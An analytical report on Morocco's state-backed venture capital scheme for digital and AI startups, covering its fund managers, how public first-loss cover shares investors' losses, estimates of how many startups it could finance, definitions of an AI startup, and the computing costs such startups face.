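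A well-connected foreign manager can introduce a Moroccan startup to customers abroad and to investors who might fund its next round. It may also know foreign institutions that would invest in the fund, which matters because Morocco has few large institutions that invest in venture capital. For this reason, many funds there struggle to reach a useful size, according to Launch Base Africa's *Proparco Anchors Rare Moroccan LP Position in EmTech’s New $60M Early-Stage Fund* (2026).

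Those foreign connections may be less useful than usual in 2026. Foreign investors supplied 42% of the capital invested in startups in the Middle East and North Africa in the first nine months of the year, down from 50% a year earlier, according to EnterpriseAM's *BY Venture Partners closes USD 60 mn Fund III* (2026). The American share fell from 15% to 9%. These figures cover investment in startups, not commitments to funds, but the same caution probably affects both.

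Local managers know which Moroccan companies pay their suppliers, which regulator will object, and which founder has failed before and why. Haddi stresses that venture capital requires working closely with a company on its governance and strategy, which is hard to do from another continent. EmTech's founders have already invested a $22 million fund almost entirely in Morocco. None of this guarantees good returns, but the sponsors can examine the founders' record.

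Foreign managers may also take Moroccan public money and invest much of it elsewhere. BY Venture Partners, a Dubai firm, has put about two-thirds of its capital into companies outside the Middle East and North Africa, even though a Dubai public fund is the lead investor in its newest fund. That may suit Dubai, but Morocco wants a local startup industry. Its 2024 call required "substantial" ties to the country, a test loose enough to admit a foreign company with a small office in Casablanca. A minimum share of the money for companies with most of their staff in Morocco would be easier to enforce.

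The requirement for local teams helps only if those teams have some power over investment decisions. A Casablanca office that can recommend deals but not vote on them would only be scouting. The contracts could require at least one senior decision-maker to live in Morocco.

Partnerships may avoid some of these problems. Outlierz will choose startups, while Mediterrania will introduce them to the companies it owns, which could become their customers. iAfrica cautions that such introductions can be slow to produce contracts because purchasing and compliance checks at large firms take a long time. The consortium of Sienna and AlphaVest may be trying to divide the work in a similar way.

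The ministry chose 500 Global to help run Startup Venture Building, a public programme that prepares young companies for investors, so the firm will get to know many Moroccan founders before its own fund opens. This is useful, but it creates a conflict of interest if 500 Global steers the programme's best companies towards its own fund. The ministry could reduce the risk by giving all nine managers the same access to the programme's companies.

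### How failure would show

The most visible failure would be managers who never close a fund. One or two dropouts out of nine would be unremarkable, and the partners call the nine a "first list", so they may intend to add others. The size of the lost fund matters more than the number of dropouts. Losing an average fund would cut the total by about 280 million dirhams, while losing EmTech II could cut it by 600 million. If no fund had reached a first closing by the end of 2027, the government would have missed its own timetable, and nearly four years would have passed since the call.

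Funds could also close with public money alone. This failure is harder to spot because the announcement of a closing may give only the total raised. NVM's fund for the Lazio region of Italy raised €23.6 million at its first closing, including €18.8 million (80%) from a regional public fund. The public share would fall to 54% if the fund reached its €35 million target without more public money. A high public share at the first closing therefore doesn't prove that private investors have stayed away, though it would be a bad sign at the final closing.

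Because development banks count as third parties, EmTech II could close with money from only Proparco, the IFC and the Moroccan sponsors. A reader could tell whether this had happened only from a list of investors and amounts for each closing, or at least a split between public and private money.

A fund can raise plenty of private money on time and still have nobody able to assess an AI company. The best early evidence of that ability would be the names and careers of the people on its investment committee, which votes on each deal. If none of them has built or sold an AI product, and the manager has no regular technical adviser, its AI investments will depend heavily on what founders and other investors tell it. A long list of "AI companies" in its portfolio would not show that the manager can assess them, because a manager who can't judge the technology also can't tell whether the label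 is accurate.

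## How the state would share investors' losses

The nine managers have to persuade other investors to put money into young companies, many of which will fail. To help, the ministry has offered to take some of the losses. Press accounts of the scheme do not give the terms that determine how much the offer is worth to investors and how much it could cost the state.

### Two kinds of support

Each startup fund can receive first-loss cover or an investment that Tamwilcom makes on the ministry's behalf, according to Challenge's report on the November 2025 agreement.

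With direct investment, Tamwilcom would become one more investor in the fund. If it invested on the same terms as everyone else, its money would make the fund bigger but wouldn't protect the other investors from losses. A bank that put in 20 million dirhams would still lose 6 million if the fund lost 30%.

With first-loss cover, the state takes the first losses, up to a limit. Nezha Hayat, FM6I's director general, said at the signing that this would encourage funds to "dare to invest earlier, more strongly and more frequently", Le7tv reported.

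A government can provide the cover by promising to pay later, like an insurer, or by putting cash into the fund at the start and agreeing to be paid last. Only the second option uses budget money in the year the government commits to it.

Morocco probably plans to use last-in-line stakes, at least for some funds. Khalid Safir, the head of CDG, called the arrangement a "catalytic tranche", and a tranche is a layer of a fund's capital with its own place in the order of payment. The partners also count the ministry's contribution towards the funds' combined size, which would make little sense if the ministry were only promising to pay later. But the agreement offers cover *or* investment, which would be odd wording if the cover were itself an investment.

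Tamwilcom has a separate $300 million risk-sharing arrangement with the IFC to help small and medium-sized firms get finance, according to Le360. Le360 does not connect this arrangement with the startup funds.

### What decree 2.26.576 settles

Under the August 2026 decree, the scheme's 347 million dirhams will go to venture capital funds that finance digital startups, La Nouvelle Tribune reports. For now, only funds run by the nine preselected managers are eligible. AI companies would presumably count as digital, but neither press account of the decree mentions a preference for them.

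The decree gives the scheme three years to invest. This limit probably applies to when Tamwilcom can put money into funds, not to how long the loss cover lasts, because funds usually last about ten years and three-year cover would expire long before investors could use it.

La Nouvelle Tribune and Daoudi both drew on the ministry's statement about the decree. Neither gives the cover's limit, price or duration, or explains what happens to the state's share of any gains. The decree's full text may settle some of these points, or the ministry may have left them to the unsigned contracts with the managers. The partners promise conditions in line with the best international standards in venture capital, but that doesn't narrow the terms much, because governments have used very different ones.

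If the ministry put all 347 million dirhams into last-in-line stakes and the nine funds reached their planned 2.5 billion, the state's stakes would make up about 14% of the total, which gives a rough idea of how much protection investors could get.

The cover is less generous than it looks, because fees alone could use it up. Fees of 2% a year would leave the funds only 2 billion dirhams to invest. If the startups' shares kept their original value, the funds would return 2 billion, 500 million less than investors had paid in. The state would lose its whole 347 million, and the other investors would lose the remaining 153 million, or about 7% of their money.

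### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Morocco's terms. A fund raises 100 million dirhams, 80 million from private investors and 20 million from the state. Ten years later it pays everything out at once. The amounts are after yearly fees and leave out the manager's share of profits.

Suppose private investors put 80 million into the fund, the state puts in 20 million, and the fund returns 70 million. If they share the proceeds in proportion to their investments, the private investors get 56 million, a loss of 24 million, and the state gets 14 million. If the state's 20 million is a first-loss tranche, the state gets nothing until the private investors have recovered their 80 million. The private investors therefore receive all 70 million, which reduces their loss to 10 million, and the state loses its entire investment.

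Suppose the fund returns 200 million. With equal sharing, the private investors get 160 million and the state gets 40 million. First-loss cover makes no difference, because there is no loss to cover. If the state also agreed to limit its gain to 5 million, it would get 25 million and the private investors would get 175 million.

A contract can therefore give private investors protection against losses, a larger share of gains, or both. The table shows what they would receive.

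| Fund returns (million dirhams) | Equal sharing | First-loss cover | State's gain limited to 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 70 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 70 |
| 80 | 64 | 80 | 64 | 80 |
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 175 | 175 |
| 400 | 320 | 320 | 375 | 375 |

First-loss cover is worth at most 16 million to the private investors, when the fund returns 80 million. It is worth less if the fund returns less, and nothing if the fund loses everything, because the state then has no money left in the fund to give up. The value of the limit on the state's gain keeps rising as the fund returns more. It is worth 15 million to the private investors when the fund returns 200 million and 55 million when it returns 400 million.

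Loss cover also wouldn't compensate investors for waiting ten years. Investors who put in 80 million and got exactly that back would have no nominal loss, but the same money in bonds paying 3% a year would have grown to about 107.5 million, so even fully protected investors need some reason to expect a gain.

### Which investors each would attract

First-loss cover should appeal most to pension funds, insurers and banks. They manage other people's money, and their boards and regulators are more likely to ask about a loss than about a missed gain. Ten years ago, disappointing returns from some earlier private equity funds had made institutional investors in Morocco more reluctant to invest, according to a World Bank analysis reported by Le360. Cover would only partly address that worry, because a fund can also disappoint investors by making a small profit, which leaves no loss for the state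 to absorb.

A larger share of gains should appeal more to investors who think they can recognise a good manager or startup, such as specialist venture investors, founders who have sold a company, and large firms looking for new technology. An investor who expects a fund to quadruple its money has little use for protection against a 20% loss.

The choice depends partly on how well the state expects the funds to do. Morocco's earlier programme, Innov Invest, gave third-party investors a larger share of the returns, according to a World Bank account reported by allAfrica. The Bank says newer schemes add first-loss protection to concentrate public support on the risks that private investors find hardest to bear. That makes sense if Moroccan institutions stay away because they fear losing money, but it is the wrong remedy if they doubt that any Moroccan startup will become very valuable.

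First-loss cover is also an awkward fit with the government's ambitions, because it adds nothing to what an investor earns from a unicorn, a startup worth at least $1 billion. At the signing, Seghrouchni said the national digital strategy aimed to produce two unicorns and ten scale-ups (startups that have grown large).

### Whether loss cover encourages caution

Venture capital depends on a few large successes, so a good fund must be willing to back companies that will probably fail but could become enormous. A common argument against first-loss cover is that it rewards investors for avoiding failure, while a larger share of gains rewards them for finding the successes.

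The argument is easier to test with three invented funds. Each has 80 million dirhams from private investors and 20 million from the state, and each returns 110 million on average. They differ only in how much risk they take:

- the steady fund always returns 110 million;
- the moderate fund has an even chance of returning 80 million or 140 million;
- the bold fund has a three-in-four chance of returning 40 million and a one-in-four chance of returning 320 million.

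| Private investors' average receipts (million dirhams) | Equal sharing | First-loss cover | State's gain limited to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fund | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Moderate fund | 88 | 96 | 89.5 |
| Bold fund | 88 | 94 | 97.75 |

A larger share of gains makes the bold fund clearly the most attractive, as the critics say. They are only half right about loss cover. It does encourage some risk, because it makes the moderate and bold funds better for investors than the steady fund, which never has a loss to cover. But it makes the moderate fund slightly better than the bold one. It most favours a fund that often loses a little, and the best venture funds don't behave that way.

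Loss cover may have little effect on actual investments, because managers, not investors, choose the startups. A manager who takes 20% of the fund's profits would earn 2 million on average from the steady fund, 4 million from the moderate one and 11 million from the bold one. First-loss cover changes none of these amounts if the contract calculates the manager's share from the whole fund's profits. The manager still has a strong reason to look for large successes, though also a reputation to protect. Loss cover is more likely to influence which managers investors choose, since a cautious pension fund will look for a cautious manager.

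Israel's experience is consistent with the critics' argument but doesn't prove it. In 1992 Israel set up Inbal, a state insurer that guaranteed up to 70% of the capital of venture funds listed on the Tel Aviv stock exchange. The results were poor. In 1993 it launched Yozma, which invested alongside private partners and let them buy the state's share at roughly its original cost plus interest, so partners in a very successful fund could keep nearly all of the gain. Other governments copied Yozma. But Yozma also brought in experienced foreign investors and didn't require funds to list on a stock exchange, so the two programs differed in more than how they treated losses and gains.

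In 1975, West Germany's government agreed to bear up to 75% of the losses of a new venture capital company, WFG, which went on to lose money. WFG also let founders buy back its shares at cost plus modest interest, which gave away much of the profit from its best investments. Those terms would make it hard for any venture fund to succeed, whether or not the state covered its losses.

### Careless investors

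Investors who are protected from losses have less reason to check where their money is going. In the worked example, if the fund's value falls from 100 million to 80 million, the private investors lose 16 million when all investors lose the same share of their money, but nothing when they have first-loss cover.

Morocco's public partners have done some checking of their own, but they will also judge the nine managers partly on their ability to attract third-party investors, as Le360 reported. This is a good test of a manager when those investors are risking their own money. It becomes less reliable as the state takes on more of the risk, because generous loss cover could attract investors even to a weak manager.

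The usual answer is to make managers invest some of their own money, often 1% or 2% of the fund. This works only if the state's loss cover excludes the manager's stake. A contract could go further by putting that stake with the state's money in the tranche repaid last, so that the manager and the state lose money before any outside investor does.

The state can also cover part of each loss instead of all of it, which leaves private investors some reason to avoid even small losses. Suppose the state bears half of the fund's losses, up to its 20 million. If the fund returns 90 million, the private investors lose 5 million, instead of nothing under full first-loss cover. If it returns 70 million, they get 65 million, compared with 56 million under equal sharing and 70 million under full cover.

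The cost to the state also depends on whether the cover applies to the whole fund or to each startup. Suppose a fund puts 10 million dirhams into each of ten startups. Seven fail completely, two return 10 million each, and one returns 130 million. The fund has turned 100 million into 150 million, so the state would owe nothing if it covered the fund as a whole. But if it had agreed to bear half the loss on each startup, it would owe 35 million despite the fund's 50 million profit. The 2025 agreement offers cover to funds, which suggests that Morocco has chosen the cheaper version.

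### The cost to the budget

Loss cover can be expensive even when a fund makes money on average. In the moderate fund above, the state puts in 20 million dirhams. With equal sharing it would get back 22 million on average, but if it covers the first losses, it gets back only 14 million. The 8 million difference is a subsidy to the private investors. The budget would show only a 20 million investment, and the loss would appear in the 2030s, probably under a different minister.

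A promise to pay later would hide the cost even better, because no investment would appear in the budget. The government could correct this by estimating the likely loss and recording it in the year it signs the contract, as the United States has done with federal loan guarantees since the early 1990s. A fixed limit on the cover would also help, because parliament would know the most the state could lose. Last-in-line stakes paid from the 347 million would automatically have such a limit.

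Another option is for the state to charge for covering losses. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° II-4540* (2023), the French government proposed a state guarantee that investment funds would pay for. It would cover losses on bonds and participating loans, a form of long-term business lending, made from 2024 through 2029. According to a European Commission decision on a French guarantee for similar investments, that guarantee was meant to give companies long-term finance without the change in governance that new shareholders would bring.

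France's idea is harder to apply to venture capital. A lender can usually hope for no more than repayment with interest, so protection against loss addresses most of its concerns, and it can pay for that protection from fairly predictable income. A venture fund has no steady income and may wait years for its first profitable sale. A fee low enough to be practical might also recover little of the cost. A fee of 1% a year on 20 million of cover would bring in 2 million over ten years, a quarter of the 8 million subsidy in the example.

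The state could instead be paid for bearing the first losses by keeping its full share of the gains, as the first-loss columns in both tables assume. It therefore has good reason not to limit its gains as well. If it limited them to 5 million, it would get back an average of 12.5 million from the moderate fund and 6.25 million from the bold one, after putting 20 million into each.

### Paying investors who would have come anyway

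Some of the subsidy will go to investors who did not need it. Proparco agreed to invest in EmTech's second fund before the Moroccan state had signed a contract with any of the nine managers. Proparco may have hoped for first-loss cover but could not have counted on it. If EmTech's fund later receives the cover, the part that protects Proparco's money may not have attracted any investor.

Trying to solve this by excluding investors who have already committed would punish those who moved first, and next time everyone would wait for the state to sign. Excluding the state's own institutions would be safer. According to allAfrica, Tarik Haddi, the Casablanca fund manager, describes FM6I and CDG as co-investors in the funds and Tamwilcom as the body that reduces risk. If Tamwilcom's cover extends to every other investor, it will protect FM6I and CDG too. If, for example, those two supplied 750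 million of the 2,153 million dirhams that has to come from outside the ministry, about 35% of the protection would go to public bodies. That share would cost the state as a whole nothing extra, since one part of the state would be compensating another, but it would not attract private money.

Morocco could also require matching, where the state pays in only when private investors do. In the worked example, the contract might release one dirham of public money for every four of private money. This would stop a manager from closing a fund with state money alone, as long as the contract did not count development banks as private. Matching would not show whether the private investors had joined because of the loss cover.

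To find that out, the government would need to know how much similar funds could raise without first-loss cover. The 2025 agreement allows both first-loss cover and investment on equal terms, so Tamwilcom could make a rough comparison by offering cover to some funds, investing in others on equal terms, and publishing how much private money each one raised. Nine funds at different stages are too few for a firm answer, but if those without cover raised private money just as easily, the ministry would have good reason to stop offering cover.

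## How many startups the money could finance, and which count as AI

If the nine funds raise their full 2.5 billion dirhams, they could invest in roughly 160 startups over five years, or about 32 a year. Morocco had 26 recorded equity deals (sales of new shares to investors) in 2025. How many of the 160 would count as AI companies depends largely on the definition used, and the government has not given one.

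### The size of the market

Tarik Haddi said in his interview, carried by allAfrica, that venture investment in Moroccan startups rose from about $26 million in 2022 to nearly $95 million in 2024 and stayed at that level in 2025. *2025 Africa Tech Venture Capital*, an annual survey by the venture capital firm Partech, puts the 2025 total at $79 million, 5% less than the year before. That implies about $83 million for 2024, which is lower than Haddi's figure, probably because his source counted some deals that Partech left out. By Partech's count, startups in Kenya raised $539 million in equity in 2025, those in Nigeria $412 million and those in Egypt $358 million.

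The 2026 figures are lower. Moroccan startups raised $28 million in the first half of the year, according to *Morocco's Startups Raised $28 Million This Year* (Elmarhar, 2026). *H1 2026* (The Big Deal, 2026), a newsletter's tally of African deals, similarly puts the total above $25 million, with at least ten startups funded. In the third quarter, Moroccan startups raised $2.1 million in two deals, or 0.13% of the total for the Middle East and North Africa, according to *Moroccan startups raised $2.1Million. The rest of the region attracted billions* (El Khyat, 2026), which uses figures from the startup platform Wamda. The two periods add up to about $30 million over nine months, though the tallies follow different rules.

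In a market this small, one deal can greatly change the funding total. In October the health company ABA Life signed an agreement for $40 million, more than that nine-month total.

The government had hoped for much more. Its strategy, *Digital Morocco 2030* (2024), set a target for startups to raise 2 billion dirhams in 2026 and 7 billion in 2030, up from 260 million in 2022. At 9.8 dirhams to the dollar, $30 million is about 295 million dirhams, or 15% of the 2026 target. Even with ABA Life's $40 million, the total would be about a third of that target.

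The same articles sometimes cite a much larger figure, the record 6.5 billion dirhams that Moroccan private equity funds raised from investors in 2025, according to Le360's *Levées de fonds* (2026). This is not the amount that startups received. Seed and venture capital accounted for 60% of private equity deals that year, but most of the money went to more established companies.

### From 2.5 billion dirhams to 160 companies

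If the nine funds reach their target, they will have about 2 billion dirhams for startups after ten years of fees at 2% a year. Le Site Info reports that under Innov Invest, the earlier state programme, four funds put more than 500 million dirhams into about 40 startups. At that average of about 12.5 million each, 2 billion dirhams would finance about 160 companies. Over five years, that is 400 million dirhams (about $41 million) and 32 companies a year.

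The number of startups the fund could finance depends heavily on the average investment. Partech's figures, $79 million across 26 deals, give an average of about $3 million, or 30 million dirhams, per deal. The average was higher for ten startups whose founders met Morocco's industry minister, Ryad Mezzour, in Rabat. Le360 reports that they had raised 490 million dirhams in total, or 49 million each.

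| Average investment per company (million dirhams) | Basis | Companies financed | Companies a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Assumed, mostly pre-seed and small seed investments | 400 | 80 |
| 12.5 | Innov Invest's funds | 160 | 32 |
| 30 | Average Moroccan equity deal in 2025 | 67 | 13 |
| 49 | Total raised by each of the ten startups | 41 | 8 |

The bottom two rows underestimate how many startups the fund could finance, because several investors usually share a round. They still show how that number would fall if the managers preferred a few large investments to many small ones.

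Four of the nine funds are meant for Series A and later, so some of the investments will have to be large. Partech's average African round was $1.7 million at seed and $7.0 million at Series A. If a Moroccan fund paid half of each round, it would spend about 8 million dirhams on a seed investment and 34 million on a Series A. With the 2 billion dirhams split equally between the two stages, the funds could make about 155 investments. With three-quarters of it in Series A, they could make about 105. Some companies would receive more than one of these investments, since startups are meant to move from one fund to the next.

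If everything goes to plan, 160 startups is a reasonable central estimate, but it is easier to think of reasons for a lower number than a higher one. The managers may not raise the full amount, and at least two of them are planning funds that also invest in other African countries. If a quarter of the money went abroad, the estimate would fall to 120.

The new funds may struggle to spend the money well. An extra 400 million dirhams a year is about half of what Moroccan startups raised in equity in 2025. If the number of good companies doesn't grow, the new funds will compete with existing investors for the same deals and push up the price of shares. If 10 million dirhams buys 12.5% of a startup instead of 20%, a fund that wants 40 million back needs someone to buy the whole company for 320 million dirhams instead of 200 million (ignoring any later share issues). The founders would give up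 less of their company, but they might struggle to find a buyer at that price.

The ten startups at the minister's meeting employed just over 1,700 people, or about 170 each. If the funds produced 41 more companies of that size, those companies would employ roughly 7,000 people, equal to a seventh of the 50,000 AI-related jobs that the government wants by 2030. But the ten startups work in fields such as payments, deliveries, recruitment and farming, and the ministry's list of their sectors does not include AI.

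### What makes a startup an AI startup

A strict definition of an AI startup would cover only companies that build their own AI models. Very few Moroccan startups could afford to compete with the largest developers. Laboratories that build large, general-purpose models raised $80 billion in 2025, according to Partech, and Morocco's entire fund is about 0.3% of that. A startup could still train a small model for Moroccan Arabic or for one kind of medical scan, although it would have to pay for computing.

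A broader definition would include companies whose main product depends on AI, even if another company built the model. For example, a startup might rent a language model from an American or French developer, connect it to Moroccan tax rules, and sell the result to accountants. The startup would contribute the data, the software around the model and its knowledge of the customers.

The loosest definition of an AI startup is any company that uses AI. That probably covers nearly every software startup in 2026, because even a founder with no AI product can use AI to write code or answer customers' emails.

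The definition based on the main product seems the most useful for a fund. One test is whether a company could still sell that product without AI. A food delivery company that lost its chatbot would still deliver food, but a company that sold automated readings of X-rays would have nothing left to sell. Some cases fall in between, such as a lender that approves loans with AI but could go back to using human analysts at a higher cost. An investment committee could decide those individually.

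According to Partech's survey, most AI in African startups does practical jobs such as scoring loan applications, detecting fraud, planning deliveries and helping with diagnoses. Investors tend to classify these startups as fintech, healthtech or business software, even when AI is central to what they do, which helps explain why AI companies can be hard to find in the statistics.

The sectors the Moroccan partners have published for the startup funds, such as fintech and agritech, describe a startup's customers rather than its technology. A company that uses AI to spot crop disease would count as agritech. AI companies can therefore qualify even though AI isn't on the list, but the list gives them no advantage over a farm marketplace that doesn't use AI.

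An official count of AI companies would mean little without its definition, because a minister could choose one that gives a flattering number. In an invented example with 160 companies, the minister could report five AI companies by counting only those that build models, 40 by judging each company by its main product, or 150 by counting every company that uses AI.

### Whether to reserve a share for AI

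None of the published accounts of the scheme mentions a share of the money reserved for AI.

If the ministry reserved a quarter, AI companies would get 500 million of the 2 billion dirhams. At the Innov Invest average, that would finance 40 of them, or eight a year. Managers would have a reason to hire someone who understands AI, and founders would know the money was available before they gave up a salary to start a company. The press would also have some justification for calling it an AI fund.

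Morocco may not have enough suitable companies to fill an AI quota, which would also be a problem for a specialist AI fund. A manager with a quota to fill could back weak companies, or leave the money uninvested while still charging fees on it. The easiest solution would be to classify more companies as AI companies, but a loose definition would defeat the quota's purpose because funds could meet it without changing any of their investments.

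Oman has gone further than a quota by supporting a dedicated AI fund. The Omani firm Phaze Ventures launched two funds in the autumn of 2026 to back AI startups in Oman and abroad, according to Arab News' *Startup Wrap*. It aims to raise more than $75 million across the two and already has over $40 million committed. Future Fund Oman is supporting the one that focuses on Oman. A dedicated fund avoids having to push a reluctant generalist manager into AI. But Phaze can also look for companies outside Oman, an option that a fund limited to Moroccan AI startups would not have.

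For Morocco, a reporting rule may be a better first step than a quota. The contracts could require each manager to list publicly the companies it backs and explain in a sentence what AI does in each product. If AI companies had received very little money after two or three years, the ministry could find out whether managers were rejecting good ones or not meeting any.

### Three Moroccan AI companies

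ABA Life has by far the largest deal. It is due to receive $40 million from Admaius Capital Partners to expand in Morocco and abroad, though in October 2026 the agreement still needed approval from Morocco's Competition Council. The company provides clinical services and health technology, including a platform called Mediot, and its strategy combines AI with telemedicine, medical devices and connected infrastructure.

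It is debatable whether ABA Life is an AI startup. AI is one of several technologies in its plans, and since it provides clinical services, it would presumably still have patients without AI. The investment, about 390 million dirhams, is also too big for most of the planned funds, whose average target for a whole startup fund is around 280 million. A company can evidently raise a large sum in Morocco without the catalytic scheme, though one deal is weak evidence about a two-person startup's chances.

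AH Digital, in Agadir, is much closer to what people usually mean by an AI startup. It automates office and factory work for small and medium-sized firms. It builds AI agents that can interpret a quotation, produce documents, update customer records or flag anomalies, founder Hassan Ahlaou said in an interview for Yabiladi's *Artificial Intelligence in Morocco*.

One customer, a Moroccan manufacturer that Ahlaou did not name, had problems in several important operations. AH Digital installed a system that analyses the manufacturer's data and detects unusual behaviour in real time. Ahlaou said the system caught several serious incidents before they caused expensive stoppages, but gave no figures for the savings. Technopark, the network of business centres, has supported AH Digital, including with a trip to the VivaTech fair in Paris. Ahlaou mentioned no outside investment in the interview.

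AH Digital passes the test of taking the AI away, but may still be a poor fit for venture capital. Ahlaou calls it an agency. An agency that studies each client's operations and builds something to suit them needs more staff as it wins more clients. It can be a good business without growing fast enough to make up for a fund's losses on other startups. AH Digital would be more attractive to a fund if it could sell one maintenance system to a hundred factories with few changes.

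Ahlaou also said that AI can now produce in weeks what used to take months. This makes it cheaper to start a company like AH Digital, or a competitor to it. Ahlaou thinks many new agencies use "AI" as a marketing buzzword, and would judge them by whether they understand the client's business and can show a return on the client's money. This is a reasonable test for a fund manager to use too, though Ahlaou, as a founder, probably expects AH Digital to pass it.

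Bespoke AI appears from public information to be at an earlier stage. It was one of 19 startups in the second group of the Morocco Accelerator, a growth programme that the digital ministry runs with Technopark and the American firm Plug and Play. The organisers pointed to the growing place of AI in that group, allAfrica reported in spring 2026. Their announcement lists the companies but doesn't include what each one sells, who buys it or how much it has raised. A name with "AI" in it is weak evidence about a product, and some of the other 18 startups may depend on AI just as much.

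These three startups don't represent the whole sector, but each would pose a different problem for a fund manager. ABA Life needs more money than most of the funds could provide. AH Digital has a working service but would have to show that it can grow like a software company. The manager would first have to establish the basic facts about Bespoke AI.

### Where new companies would come from

The government's main response to the shortage of companies is Startup Venture Building, a program that the digital ministry and Tamwilcom launched in Rabat on 17 December 2025. It has more than 700 million dirhams to support over 800 startups in three years (Njoya, 2025, *Morocco launches startup support program, more than 800 to benefit*). This money is separate from the 2.5 billion dirham fund and reaches founders before most venture funds would consider them.

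The programme offers four kinds of finance:

- a monthly living allowance for experienced founders;
- a grant of up to 200,000 dirhams to build a prototype and test the market;
- an interest-free loan of up to 500,000 dirhams to start selling;
- a seed loan of between 500,000 and 2 million dirhams to grow.

The allowance may matter most for AI, because people who can build AI products often have well-paid jobs to give up. *Digital Morocco 2030* set it at 70% of salary, with a cap of 40,000 dirhams before tax. If the cap applies to the salary, as the wording suggests, a founder could receive at most 28,000 dirhams a month.

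Few startups can receive the full grant and both full loans. Together these come to 2.7 million dirhams, so the 700 million dirham budget would run out after about 260 startups, unless Tamwilcom lent out repayments again. Split evenly among the 800 startups, the budget would come to 875,000 dirhams each, and it may also have to pay the organisations that train and advise the founders. Most of the 800 will probably get advice and a small grant or loan, which may be enough to test whether an idea works.

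Loans are an odd way to finance startups, which are so likely to fail, but they let founders keep all their shares. They can make it harder to raise money later, because a new investor would rather pay for engineers than repay an old loan.

The organisations working with founders include Technopark, CEED Morocco, Flat6Labs and 500 Global. They are also supposed to introduce startups to large companies that might give them a first contract, according to Wamda's *Tamwilcom launches $69 million venture-building programme to support 800 Moroccan startups*.

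The Morocco Accelerator takes companies that are already growing. Its third group, in October 2026, had 20 startups (El Youssoufi, 2026, *The Morocco Accelerator*). Plug and Play helps run the accelerator and is also one of the nine preselected fund managers. This gives it an early view of promising companies and a possible conflict of interest, as 500 Global has in the venture-building programme.

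All this is meant to help Morocco reach 1,000 startups by 2026 and 3,000 by 2030, up from about 380 in 2022. CairoScene's *$140M Funding Programme Launched for Startups in Morocco* (2025) reported that Seghrouchni's ministry presented both targets with its startup budget in 2025. Seghrouchni repeated the goal of 3,000 in an April 2026 speech, but Le Reporter's account of it gives no current total, so it is unclear whether Morocco has reached 1,000 with less than a month of 2026 left.

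The ministry said in April that it had supported nearly 800 startups since the GITEX Africa fair began. Much of the support consists of paying 95% of the cost of taking part in the fair, and the figure may include companies that have since closed. It isn't a count of Morocco's startups, or of companies in the venture-building programme, which also has a target of 800.

Going from 1,000 startups to 3,000 in four years would take a net gain of 500 a year. The venture-building programme plans to support about 270 a year, and some of those already exist. Even if all of them were new and survived, the programme would supply only about half of the increase.

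Tunisia had given an official startup label to about 1,400 companies since 2018, but kept only 160 after a review in 2026, according to Gnet news' *Startups : le label retiré à neuf entreprises sur dix*. The others had closed or had not kept their commitments. *Digital Morocco 2030* also proposes a startup label. If Morocco counts labels to measure progress towards 3,000, it will need to remove closed companies from the count every year.

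The funds need companies that can raise a second and third round, which are much rarer. Partech found that 5% of the African startups that raised seed money in 2023 had reached Series A two years later, compared with 12.7% of the 2019 group. If 200 of the 800 startups in the venture-building programme raise a seed round, between 10 and 25 would reach Series A within two years at those rates. If half of the 2 billion dirhams is for Series A, at 34 million per investment, the managers will need about 29 companies.

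The true rate could be higher. So few startups reached Series A partly because investors had become more cautious, and the new funds would make Series A money easier to find. But the fund managers may start investing in 2027, when many of the programme's startups will still be building prototypes, so the first Series A investments will have to go mostly to companies that already exist.

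## Computing power, data, staff and customers

A Moroccan AI startup that raised 12.5 million dirhams (about $1.28 million), the average under Innov Invest, would still need a model, computers to run it, engineers, customers, and data in those customers' languages. The government has plans for all of these, but by December 2026 it had put few of them into operation.

| Need | In operation by December 2026 | Planned |
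|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Foreign cloud services, including an Oracle site in Casablanca | A 50-megawatt sovereign data centre and a 500-megawatt one in Dakhla |
| Models | Foreign models, and a few open ones adapted to Moroccan Arabic | More Moroccan models built with Mistral |
| Data | Research datasets in Moroccan Arabic and Amazigh | A National Data Factory for public-sector data |
| Staff | Graduates of existing universities | Four parts of the Jazari network, then one in every region |
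| Customers | Mostly private firms | AI trials in government offices |

### Three ways to get a model

The quickest way for a startup to begin is to pay a foreign company each time it uses that company's model. It could also adapt an open-weight model (a finished model that its developer publishes for others to run and alter) or train its own from scratch.

The calculations here assume a price of $5 per million tokens for a leading foreign model and $3 an hour to rent a powerful AI chip. (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.) These are round figures because prices differ between suppliers and change every few months. Real prices could easily be half or double these.

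Suppose the startup answers customers' questions for banks, and each chat uses 10,000 tokens. At pay-per-use prices, a chat would cost 5 cents, or about half a dirham. At 100,000 chats a month, the bill would be about 590,000 dirhams a year, which is less than two engineers would cost at an assumed 30,000 dirhams a month each.

Adapting an open-weight model can be cheap. In *GemMaroc*, Skiredj, Azhari and colleagues (2025) started from the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). They used another Google model to translate most of several existing collections of English questions and answers into Moroccan Arabic, known as Darija, then trained a small set of extra parameters on the result. This took 48 chip-hours, which would cost $144 at the assumed price. Their model scored 61.6% on a multiple-choice test in Darija, level with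 Atlas-Chat, an earlier Darija model trained on 458,000 examples. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.5% and Atlas-Chat scored 48.4%.

The $144 excludes failed attempts and the researchers' time. The startup would also have to pay to run the model. Renting two chips, one as a spare, would cost about 515,000 dirhams a year, however little they were used. On these assumptions, above about 88,000 chats a month, an adapted model becomes cheaper than paying by use.

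Training a language model from scratch takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text. Fanar Star, a Qatari model that Skiredj and colleagues describe, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.2 × 10²² operations. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take 29,000 hours to do this, at a cost of about 860,000 dirhams. A model with ten times the parameters and 15 times the text would need 150 times as much computing.

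| Route | Computing cost (dirhams) | What 12.5 million dirhams would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Paying by use | 0.49 a chat | 25 million chats |
| Adapting an open-weight model | 1,400 a training run, then 515,000 a year | 8,900 training runs, or 24 years of operation |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model | 860,000 a run | 14 runs |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model | 129 million a run | A tenth of one run |

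A startup could therefore afford the computing to train a small general model, but this would be a strange use of the money. The startup would also have to pay for trial runs and for people to collect and clean a trillion tokens, and the resulting model would be much weaker than those it could rent.

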